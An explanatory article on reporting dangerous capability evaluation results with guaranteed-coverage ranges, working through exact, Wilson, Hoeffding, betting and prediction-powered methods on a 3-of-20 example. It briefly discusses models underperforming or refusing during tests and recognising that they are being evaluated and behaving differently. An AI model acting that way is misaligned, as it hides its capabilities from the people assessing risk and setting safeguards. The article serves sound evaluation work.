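# Reporting dangerous capability evaluation results as sets with guaranteed coverage

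## What dangerous capability tests measure and what a coverage guarantee promises

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, or can help a person do it. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. They often report the result as a point estimate, a single number such as the share of tasks the model solved. A point estimate does not show how much the result could vary by chance, which can be a lot in a small test. Other statistical methods report a range or a set of values, with a stated probability that the method captures the true value. Some of these methods are distribution-free, meaning they work whatever the shape of the data's distribution, though they still need assumptions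 about how the evaluator gathered the data.

### What evaluators test

The cheapest tests are question sets that a program can grade. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results it published with Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that experts average 0.221 on this test and the model scored 0.58. Other tests give the model a long task with many steps. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) used five tasks to test how well another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, does AI research. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly.

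Some tests require human participants. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and rate what they obtain. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a task, some with the model and some with ordinary resources such as web search. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts dangerous capability tests by the argument each supports. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one the developer has already judged acceptable. A bottleneck assessment checks for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe an attacker must have to cause serious harm. A threat simulation rehearses a large part of an attack, with safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. Uplift trials are usually threat simulations.

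### From test result to capability threshold

Developers tie these tests to decisions through a capability threshold, the level of a capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. For AI research, one sign the company looks for is a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records no such doubling.

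OpenAI's hacking threshold shows how test results can lead to a decision. The company counts a model as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. While testing a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that level based on its evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

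All these thresholds are stated in words, so somebody has to judge whether a set of scores meets them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell which higher scores would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic sets numerical marks for individual tests. On its two long virology tasks, which ask for the design of a complex process from end to end, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.01 margin on the first task made little difference because the company was already applying CB-1 safeguards to its models as a precaution, but it would matter a great deal if the safeguards depended on it.

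The counts behind such results are often tiny. Anthropic's test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene synthesis companies covers ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of them. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero on a scale of four. In the Mythos 5.2 results that Mowshowitz quotes, each of two scenarios had 16 participants. Ordinary benchmarks are far larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses as an illustration a version of MATH that has 5,000 mathematics problems.

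Much of the difference comes from the effort that long tasks require. Specialists have to write them and often grade them too, and the Frontier Model Forum says threat simulations take so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model. Legal and safety limits rule out the most direct tests. Time is also short. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for its five tasks.

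### Twenty tasks, three solved

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator draws 20 tasks at random from a large pool, gives a model one attempt at each and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The model solves three. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model with a success rate of 25% or more.

The threshold has to refer to something beyond these 20 tasks, or there would be nothing to be uncertain about. Miller takes the usual approach of treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of questions that nobody has seen in full. The model's true success rate is its average over the whole population, and the test result estimates that rate.

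The model solved 3 of 20 tasks, so the point estimate is 15%. The 25% threshold corresponds to five tasks, only two more than the model solved. A model whose true rate is exactly 25% should trigger the safeguards, but it would solve three or fewer of 20 tasks in about 23% of such tests. A standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. The threshold lies inside that interval, so the test does not establish which side of the threshold the model is on.

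### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The probability that a procedure yields a set containing the value it is supposed to contain | An evaluator who applies a procedure with 95% coverage to many tests gets a range containing the true success rate in about 95% of them. |
| Miscoverage level (α) | The tolerated probability that the set misses | A 95% set has α = 0.05, which tolerates one miss in 20 on average. |
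| Confidence range | A range for a fixed unknown quantity | The tested model's true success rate lies between 3% and 38%, at 95% confidence. |
| Prediction set | A set for a future observation | The next model in the series will solve between 1 and 9 of the tasks, at 95% coverage. |
| Exchangeability | The condition that the joint probability of the observations does not depend on their order | Twenty tasks from random draws on one pool are exchangeable, whereas the scores of 20 successive models, each stronger than the last, are not. |

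Readers easily confuse a confidence range, which estimates the model's true solve rate, with a prediction set, which is meant to contain a future result. Testing on more tasks shrinks the confidence range towards a single value, but future results still vary by chance. Even if the evaluator knew that the true rate was 15%, the model could easily solve one task or five in a fresh draw of 20, and a prediction set with about 98% coverage would have to run from zero to six.

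### What the 95% refers to

In a result such as "3% to 38%, with 95% coverage", the 95% is the share of ranges that would contain the true rate if evaluators used the same procedure many times. The true rate is fixed, but the range changes from one test to the next because each test draws different tasks and the model's answers vary. Any particular range either contains the true rate or does not, and the evaluator cannot see which. Most people misread the 95% as the chance that this model's true rate lies between 3% and 38%.

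Coverage alone reveals little about a single case. Suppose a procedure ignores the data and rolls a 20-sided die, reporting the empty set on a 1 and "0% to 100%" on any other number. This procedure has exactly 95% coverage, even though the empty set is never right and "0% to 100%" always is. Useful procedures do much better, but their guarantee is still only about how often their sets are right overall.

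The probability that the range contains a particular model's true rate also depends on which models are tested. If 90% of them have a true rate of 40%, well over the threshold, and 10% have a true rate of 10%, then about 37% of the models that solve exactly three of 20 tasks are dangerous. The range for that score, 3% to 38%, misses the true rate of every one of these dangerous models. If the proportions are reversed, the dangerous share among models with that score falls below 1%, though the score, the range and the procedure are the same. The guarantee holds in both cases because it averages over every score that a model might get. A model with a true rate of 40% solves three or fewer tasks in under 2% of tests, and the ranges from its more typical scores do contain 40%.

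In the constructed example, "95% coverage" means that the method produces a range containing the true rate in at least 95% of the tests that meet its assumptions. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this model is safe. To get a probability for this model, an evaluator has to assume beforehand how common dangerous models are, as Bayesian methods do, and the result is only as good as that assumption. Even a true rate below 25%, which satisfies the policy, establishes nothing about harm unless the policy set its threshold in the right place.

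The evaluator computes the size of a prediction set from calibration data, which are past cases with known outcomes. The coverage guarantee is an average over fresh draws of both those cases and the new case being predicted. An unlucky batch of past cases can therefore give a set that covers less than the promised 95% of new cases.

### Where the methods come from

In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson derived exact limits for a success rate from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of passes in a fixed number of independent trials with the same chance of a pass. Their limits hold for any number of trials, while the more familiar "plus or minus" formula needs a large number. Prediction sets developed separately. Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into sets with guaranteed coverage. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, traces the method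 to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, and its ideas to work by Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the early 1940s. The method relies on a fact about ranks. If 19 past errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the next one has exactly a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. From about 2021 Stephen Bates, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended such guarantees from the probability that a set misses the true value to error rates in general, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter lets through.

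### Three ways for the result to be wrong

A reassuring score can mislead because the test had too few tasks, the tasks were unrepresentative, or the model did not show what it can do. A coverage guarantee by itself addresses only the first problem. It does so well, by giving a wider range when there are fewer tasks. The range is 3% to 38% with 20 tasks, but the same method would give roughly 13% to 17% if the model had solved 300 of 2,000 tasks.

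If the tasks are unrepresentative, the range is correct for the task pool but wrong for the question the official cares about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares evaluations to laboratory experiments, where a valid result may still fail to support a broader claim. Batalis gives the example that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why a real experiment failed. Anthropic has similarly come to doubt its DNA screening test, because a good score may not indicate that the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test. Tests can also overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an uplift trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

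A coverage guarantee does not correct for a model that underperforms during testing. Suppose that four of the 17 failures in the constructed example were refusals on tasks the model could have solved. Without those refusals, it would have solved seven of the 20 tasks, or 35%, which is over the threshold. The range from 3% to 38% is still valid for how often the model succeeds *as tested*, and a test on 2,000 tasks with the same refusals would only estimate that lower rate more precisely. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in red teaming, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests, so Anthropic took several of its reported scores from an earlier version of the model without the safety training, though even that version occasionally refused.

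Refusals are visible in the transcripts, but failures caused by weak elicitation look like any other failures. Elicitation is weak when the prompting, tools and training fail to bring out the most a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that better techniques often appear soon after a release. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

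## Choosing the quantity that the set must contain

The range of 3% to 38% in the constructed example is for the model's success rate over the pool from which the evaluator drew the 20 tasks. An official may need a different quantity, such as the next model's score, which requires a different kind of set. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way testers sample, so a change in any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same. The evaluator therefore has to fix the quantity and these conditions before computing anything.

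| Quantity | Decision it serves | Set that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on these fixed tasks | Which of two models does better on a published test | Confidence range, from repeated runs of each task |
| Success rate over the wider population of such tasks | Whether the model has crossed a capability threshold | Confidence range that allows for the draw of tasks |
| Outcome of the next task | Whether a new result is odd enough to investigate | Prediction set, if the outcome has more than two values |
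| The next model's score | When to prepare safeguards and book expensive trials | Prediction set |
| The model's risk level | Which safeguards to require at release | Prediction set of levels |
| Frequency of a behaviour in deployment | How much monitoring a released model needs | Confidence range, from inputs that represent real use |

### These tasks or all tasks like them

A score of 15% on 20 tasks can describe those 20 tasks or all tasks of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), separates the two. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The average score estimates both. Benchmark accuracy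 is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently on another run. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another draw of questions might have been easier or harder.

Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example runs every task many times and finds that the model always solves the same three and never solves the other 17. The model's benchmark accuracy is then 15% with almost no uncertainty. The range for its generalized accuracy is still about 3% to 38%, because another 20 tasks from the pool might include one or six that the model can solve instead of three.

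Real tests can come close to this extreme. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The variance of a score from N tasks with R runs each is

- W/(N × R) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, and
- (B + W/R)/N as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

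Here p is the model's chance of solving a given task, W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and B is the variance of p between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that, for the typical model, pooling all 495 runs and treating them as independent gave a range about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed ones. With only one run per task, the evaluator cannot separate W from B and therefore cannot calculate the narrower range for benchmark accuracy.

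The choice can change which model appears to be ahead. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It is easy to see how. Suppose model A reliably solves five of the 20 tasks, and model B reliably solves three of those five and nothing else. On these tasks A is better beyond doubt, by 25% to 15%. But only two tasks separate the models, and if A and B were equally good across the whole pool, two such tasks would still both favour the same model half the time. (The guide also uses mixed-effects models, which can narrow the range for generalized accuracy at the price of further assumptions.)

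A capability threshold nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the evaluator's 20 tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) reserves the fixed-task rate for cases where the benchmark itself is of interest, such as a comparison of two models on the same problems or an audit of a complete list. A relative assessment, which compares a new model with an accepted older one, also needs generalized accuracy, even though it resembles such a comparison, because its usual conclusion, that the new model is no more dangerous, applies beyond the test.

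Many runs of a single task are an extreme case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on it with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The exact method gives a 95% range of about 74% to 100% for the model's success rate on this network. But the test covers only one network. Even if AISI had drawn it at random, one success on one network would give a range of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate across company networks. The result proves that the model can break into a carefully designed network, which is enough for a threshold that requires only one demonstration.

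### Why a prediction set hides the success rate

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get sets with guaranteed coverage. If an evaluator applies it directly to the 20 passes and fails, it gives a set for the outcome of the next task. The only useful sets are {solved}, {failed} and {solved, failed}.

The method drops an outcome from a 90% prediction set only if that outcome would make up 10% or less of the cases, counting the next task as another instance of it. The model solved three of 20 tasks. If it also solved the next one, it would have solved four of 21, or 19%, so "solved" stays in the set. "Failed" is more common, so it stays too. The set is therefore {solved, failed}, which covers both possible outcomes and gives the evaluator no information about the next task.

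A lower success rate can make the set smaller but the report less informative. Suppose the true rate is 3% and the evaluator has plenty of calibration data. A 95% set may miss the outcome 5% of the time, and success is rarer than that, so the set is {failed}. This set has the required coverage, since the next task ends in failure 97% of the time. But an attacker who attempted 100 such tasks could expect three successes, and an official couldn't tell that from reading "{failed}, with 95% coverage". A model with a true rate of 0.01% would get the same set.

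For a pass/fail outcome, the set shows little more than whether the model's success rate is below α. More testing doesn't help, because at 90% coverage a model with a true success rate of 15% still gets the set {solved, failed} after 20,000 tasks. Reporting a headline success rate requires a confidence interval instead.

### Scores, forecasts and risk levels

Prediction sets are useful when an outcome has many possible values and nobody has observed it yet. An older AISI test, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A prediction set for the number of steps completed in the next attempt could exclude much of the range from 0 to 32. If the result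 fell outside the set, that would be a reason to look for a fault in the test or a change in the model.

Forecasts of the next model's score help a developer prepare safeguards before it needs them. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, *Cooling Tower*, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Part of such a jump can be luck. Two identical models with a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes out of ten in about a quarter of comparisons. A prediction set for the next score has to allow for this luck as well as for real progress, so it is wider than a confidence range for the trend. It also depends on the next model resembling the earlier ones in the relevant way. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 departed so sharply from AISI's earlier trends that forecasting became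 unreliable.

Uplift can call for either kind of set. If people have already tested a model in a trial, its uplift needs a confidence range. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes using earlier trials to forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a preset limit. Such a forecast needs a prediction set. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so it would make sense to order a trial as soon as the upper end of the prediction set crosses the limit.

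Vaccaro and colleagues also define uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, whereas many trials report a difference. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but the differences are 4 and 40 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If eight unaided people each have a 10% chance of success, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

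A risk level is a judgement, so the evaluator must first specify whose judgement the set is meant to contain. A workable target is the level that a named panel would assign after a full review. The set then contains every level that cannot be excluded on the evidence so far, at the chosen coverage. OpenAI came close to this format when it said it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, after rating earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol "High". That is in effect the set {High, Critical}, but with no stated coverage. To state the coverage, OpenAI would need both the early test results and the final levels of past models.

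### One attempt or many

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at *The Last Ones* suggest a 30% chance of success in a single attempt. An attacker may not stop at one. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five independent attempts and 97% in ten. For a single task, the confidence range for p converts in the same way, so the exact 95% range of about 7% to 65% becomes 29% to over 99% for five attempts.

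Success in at least one of k attempts is the right quantity for a misuse threat model in which the attacker needs to succeed only once, can recognise success and loses little by failing. Hacking often fits this model, since an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked. The measure also suits ordinary programming, because a developer can pick the working version out of several. *CIPHER* (2026), which tests how often models write insecure cryptographic code, instead reports the share of all outputs that contain a flaw, because one safe version among ten does not help a developer who cannot tell which one it is. A novice with ten laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, may have much the same problem and could lose weeks of work on each wrong one.

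A failed hacking attempt can also set the attacker back. AISI's simulation did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts. On a monitored network, defenders might respond to a failed first attempt by blocking the attacker's way in, in which case the attempts would no longer be independent.

The formula also breaks down when an evaluator puts in a rate averaged over tasks of differing difficulty. Take three models that all average 15% per attempt on the 20 tasks, and give each of them ten attempts at every task:

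- If the model has a 15% chance on every task, it will solve 80% of the tasks at least once.
- If it has a 30% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, it will solve 49%.
- If it always solves three tasks and never solves the other 17, it will still solve 15%.

The formula gives the right figure only for the first model. Extra attempts add less on a task that the model already solves often, and nothing on a task that it cannot solve, so a formula based on the average rate gives too high a figure whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. The correct method is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^k for each task and then average the results. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) defines the measure this way. Using the average rate gives the right figure for a different threat, an attacker who makes one attempt at each of k targets drawn independently from the pool.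 With a 15% average, ten such targets give an 80% chance of at least one success, however much the targets differ in difficulty.

Working task by task has its own problem, because the evaluator has to estimate each p from a few runs. If the model fails a task five times out of five, its estimated success rate is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of success for any number of further attempts. Tironi and colleagues show that such estimates are too low on average. If the evaluator has made at least k attempts at each task, an unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. Mythos Preview's ten attempts form 252 possible groups of five, and 21 of those consist entirely of failures, so the estimate for five attempts is 92%, compared with 83% from the formula.

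When k is far larger than the number of runs, the data alone give a useful lower bound but, as Ye shows, hardly any upper bound if the model never solved some of the tasks. A task with a 1% success rate will produce ten failures in ten runs about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Tironi and colleagues draw stronger conclusions by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates across tasks. On 30 competition mathematics problems, they used five runs per problem to estimate success in at least one of 60 attempts. For all 20 models, their 95% ranges contained the figure from 80 runs, but the ranges were 25 percentage points wide on average and, because they depend on the assumed shape, are not distribution-free.

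A policy that requires safeguards at a success rate of 25% also has to state how many attempts the model gets at each task. In the constructed example, the evaluator ran one attempt per task and cannot tell whether the success rate with ten attempts would stay at 15%, below the threshold, or rise to 80%.

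## Computing a guaranteed range for a success rate

The evaluator in the constructed example wants to report the model's success rate over the whole pool of tasks, with one attempt at each. The best method for turning 3 successes in 20 into a range depends mainly on how the evaluator scores a task. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method suits pass/fail results, but partial credit requires a method that works for any score between 0 and 1.

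### Pass or fail

The exact method works by elimination. The evaluator takes a candidate for the true rate, p, and calculates how often a model with that rate would solve three or fewer of 20 tasks:

P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here X is the number of tasks solved, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 20. Such a low score becomes less likely as the candidate rate rises.

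| Candidate true rate | Chance of three or fewer successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 10.7% |
| 34.4% | 5.0% |
| 37.9% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 1.6% |

A 95% range leaves 5% for error, and the usual practice is to allow 2.5% on each side. The upper limit is therefore 37.9%. The lower limit comes from the opposite calculation. A model with a true rate of 3.2% would solve three *or more* tasks in only 2.5% of tests, so the range runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. In general, for x successes in n tasks:

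- the lower limit is the p at which P(X ≥ x) = α/2, or 0 if x = 0
- the upper limit is the p at which P(X ≤ x) = α/2, or 1 if x = n

Nobody needs to solve these equations by hand. In SciPy, a free Python library, the command is `binomtest(3, 20).proportion_ci(method="exact")`.

The upper limit is set so that it falls below the true rate only if the model scores so low that a score that low or lower had at most a 2.5% chance of occurring. The lower limit likewise has at most a 2.5% chance of being above the true rate, so the range misses the true rate at most 5% of the time.

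The method assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the pool and that each produces one pass or fail result. The tasks can differ in difficulty, because a model's chance of solving a randomly drawn task is its average success rate over the pool. Repeated attempts at the same task do not count as extra draws.

Because scores change in whole tasks, the exact range usually contains the true rate more often than its stated level. If the true rate is 15%, a nominal 95% range from 20 tasks contains it 97.8% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider the exact range too wide for this reason and prefer a Bayesian range or the Wilson score interval, an approximation from 1927. Wilson's formula gives 5.2% to 36.0% for the running example, but its coverage is close to 95% only on average over the possible true rates. With 20 tasks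 and a true rate of 0.8%, it contains the true rate in 85% of tests and overstates the danger in the rest. It can also understate the danger too often. If the true rate is 36.1%, Wilson's upper limit is too low in 3.6% of tests, against an intended 2.5%. That hardly matters on an ordinary benchmark, but when safeguards depend on the upper limit, the guarantee justifies using the exact range, even though its upper limit is two percentage points higher.

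The most familiar formula is the normal approximation. With p̂ as the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 3 of 20 this gives −0.6% to 30.6%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is seven points below the exact one. For 0 of 20 the formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, which would imply that the model can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that such ranges are too narrow on small tests.

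### When one limit is enough

A developer who wants to show that a model is *below* a threshold needs only an upper limit. The evaluator can then assign the whole 5% chance of error to the upper side, which lowers the limit for 3 of 20 from 37.9% to 34.4%, still above the 25% threshold. With 20 tasks, the upper limit falls below 25% only if the model solves at most one, and solving one gives a limit of 21.6%.

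When the model solves nothing, a one-sided limit is clearly the right report. The lower limit is zero and cannot be wrong, so reserving 2.5% for it is a waste. A model with true rate p fails all 20 tasks with probability (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

compared with 16.8% for the two-sided version. A handy approximation for zero successes in n tasks is 3/n, here 15%. So a clean score on 20 tasks is compatible with a model that solves one task in eight.

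A lower limit supports the opposite claim, that a model *has* a dangerous capability or flaw. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) sampled adversarial system prompts and tested five open-weight models for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts are risky for every model and every task, which is enough to act on without an upper limit. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network in all 12 of its runs, which gives a one-sided lower limit of 78% on its success rate for that network, compared with 74% from the two-sided range.

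The evaluator has to choose between reporting a lower or an upper limit before seeing the results. In the running example, the one-sided limits are 4.2% and 34.4%. Each has 95% coverage alone, but the range between them has only 90% coverage. An evaluator who sees the results first and quotes whichever limit looks more striking can be wrong in up to 10% of tests while claiming a 5% error rate.

### Partial credit

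Many dangerous capability tests allow partial scores. A model that completes 22 steps of a 32-step attack could score 22/32, or 0.69. Repeated attempts can also be combined into one score per task. If the model succeeds in two of five attempts at a task, the task's score is 0.4, and the 20 task scores are still independent of one another.

The simplest method for such scores is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1 and share a true mean, the chance that their average falls short of that mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives the margins:

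- one-sided upper limit = average + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))
- two-sided range = average ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

For 20 tasks, the two-sided margin is 30.4 percentage points, so an average of 15% gives a range from 0% to 45.4%. The one-sided upper limit is 42.4%.

The margin from Hoeffding's formula depends only on the number of tasks. It is wide enough for the worst case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1, and stays that wide even if every task scores exactly 0.15. The formula is good for a quick check on paper, but it is less suited to a final report because it ignores how much the scores vary.

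Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, found a much tighter method, which they explain as a series of bets. To get an upper limit, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Put the tasks in a random order before looking at any scores.
2. Take a candidate mean m and start with a wealth of 1. Before each score, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier scores.
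3. After each score x, multiply the wealth by 1 − λ(x − m). The wealth grows when a score is below m and shrinks when it is above.
4. Reject m if the wealth ever exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% limit. The upper limit is the smallest m that the bets reject.

If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, so the true mean stays in the range at least 95% of the time. If m is far above the true mean, low scores keep arriving and the wealth soon passes 20.

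Any rule for the stakes is valid as long as it does not look ahead, but a good rule gives a tighter limit. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give this one for the upper limit:

λ_i = min{1, √(2 ln(1/α) / (n × v_(i−1)))}

Here v_(i−1) is a running estimate of the variance, starting at 1/4. After score i, the estimate becomes v_i = (1/4 + Σ(x_j − a_j)²)/(i + 1), where a_j = (1/2 + x_1 + … + x_j)/(j + 1) is a running average. The stakes are larger when the scores vary less.

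Suppose the model scores 0.1 on ten tasks and 0.2 on the other ten, again an average of 15%. The scores vary so little that the stake stays at 1 throughout, and the final wealth is (0.9 + m)^10 × (0.8 + m)^10. This passes 20 at m = 31.3%, which is therefore the upper limit, compared with Hoeffding's 42.4%. With 200 tasks scored in the same pattern, the upper limit would be about 17%, compared with about 24% for Hoeffding's.

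For a two-sided range, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the starting wealth between bets that the mean is above m and bets that it is below. Each score must lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value given the scores before it. A model that learns from earlier tasks during the test would violate the second condition. The scores don't otherwise need to be independent.

The upper limit depends on the order of the tasks. With 3 passes and 17 failures, it is 19.3% if all the failures come first and 40.1% if the passes do. An evaluator who chose the order after seeing the results could therefore move the limit below the 25% threshold. To prevent this, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses a random order that does not depend on the data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also suggest averaging the final wealth over many random orders, so that the limit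 does not depend on a single random order, but this gives the higher limit of 40.1% here.

| Method | 95% range, 3 of 20 | One-sided upper limit, 3 of 20 | One-sided upper limit, 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.2% to 37.9% | 34.4% | 13.9% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 45.4% | 42.4% | 27.4% |
| Betting | depends on task order | 19.3% to 40.1%, depending on task order | 16.2% |
| Wilson (approximate) | 5.2% to 36.0% | 32.2% | 11.9% |
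| Normal (approximate) | −0.6% to 30.6% | 28.1% | 0% |

Bates and colleagues compared several guaranteed bounds by simulation, running each setting a million times. They recommend the exact method for pass/fail results and the betting method for every other bounded score.

### What a looser bound costs

Zhou and Wang compared the methods on identical simulated pass/fail data. They repeatedly simulated 200 results at a true rate of 10% and averaged each method's 95% upper limit. The average was 14.3% for the exact method, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding, so Hoeffding's limit was about twice as far above the true rate as the exact method's.

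Their main subject is a detector that decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. A developer faces the same problem when an automated grader handles the clear transcripts and experts read the others. Someone has to set the confidence threshold so that the error rate among the cases decided automatically stays within a stated limit, say 5%. A common shortcut is to choose the lowest threshold at which the *observed* error rate is within that limit.

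With 200 calibration cases and a 5% budget, this shortcut exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of Zhou and Wang's synthetic trials, depending on how common errors were. On real data from detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images, it exceeded the budget in up to 68% of random splits. Thresholds that instead used an upper limit on the error rate exceeded it in none of 2,700 synthetic runs and 2 of 3,000 real ones, at least when new cases resembled the calibration cases.

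The shortcut fails because it leaves no margin for chance and then picks the most favourable of many thresholds. Even a proper upper limit needs to be adjusted for this search. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) notes that the betting bound holds for one threshold at a time, not for all at once. Zhou and Wang correct for the search by dividing the error probability by the number of candidate thresholds, here 200.

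With this correction, certifying an error rate of at most 10% at 90% confidence takes many more cases. The exact method needs 73 accepted cases with no errors, and Hoeffding's bound needs about 380. Only 200 cases were available, so Hoeffding's bound could not have certified even a perfect detector. An evaluator who fixes one threshold in advance needs only 29 error-free cases with the exact method, even at 95% confidence.

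### Combining human and automated grades

Expert graders are slow and scarce, while an automated grader, usually another language model, can mark thousands of answers but makes mistakes. Treating its marks as correct gives a narrow range around the wrong value. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human grades to measure the automated grader's error and subtract it:

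estimate = (average automated grade on the large set) − (average of automated minus human grade on the small set)

The 95% range is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(D/n + F/N)

where n is the number of answers with both grades, N is the number with an automated grade only, D is the variance of the difference between the two grades, and F is the variance of the automated grades. N is usually large, so the width depends mostly on how consistently the two graders differ.

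Suppose a model attempts 2,100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. An automated grader marks them all, and experts also mark a random 100. The automated grader passes 24% of the other 2,000. On the 100, it matches the experts on 92 answers, passes seven that they fail, and fails one that they pass. Its pass rate on those 100 is 6 percentage points higher than the experts', so the corrected estimate is 24% − 6% = 18%.

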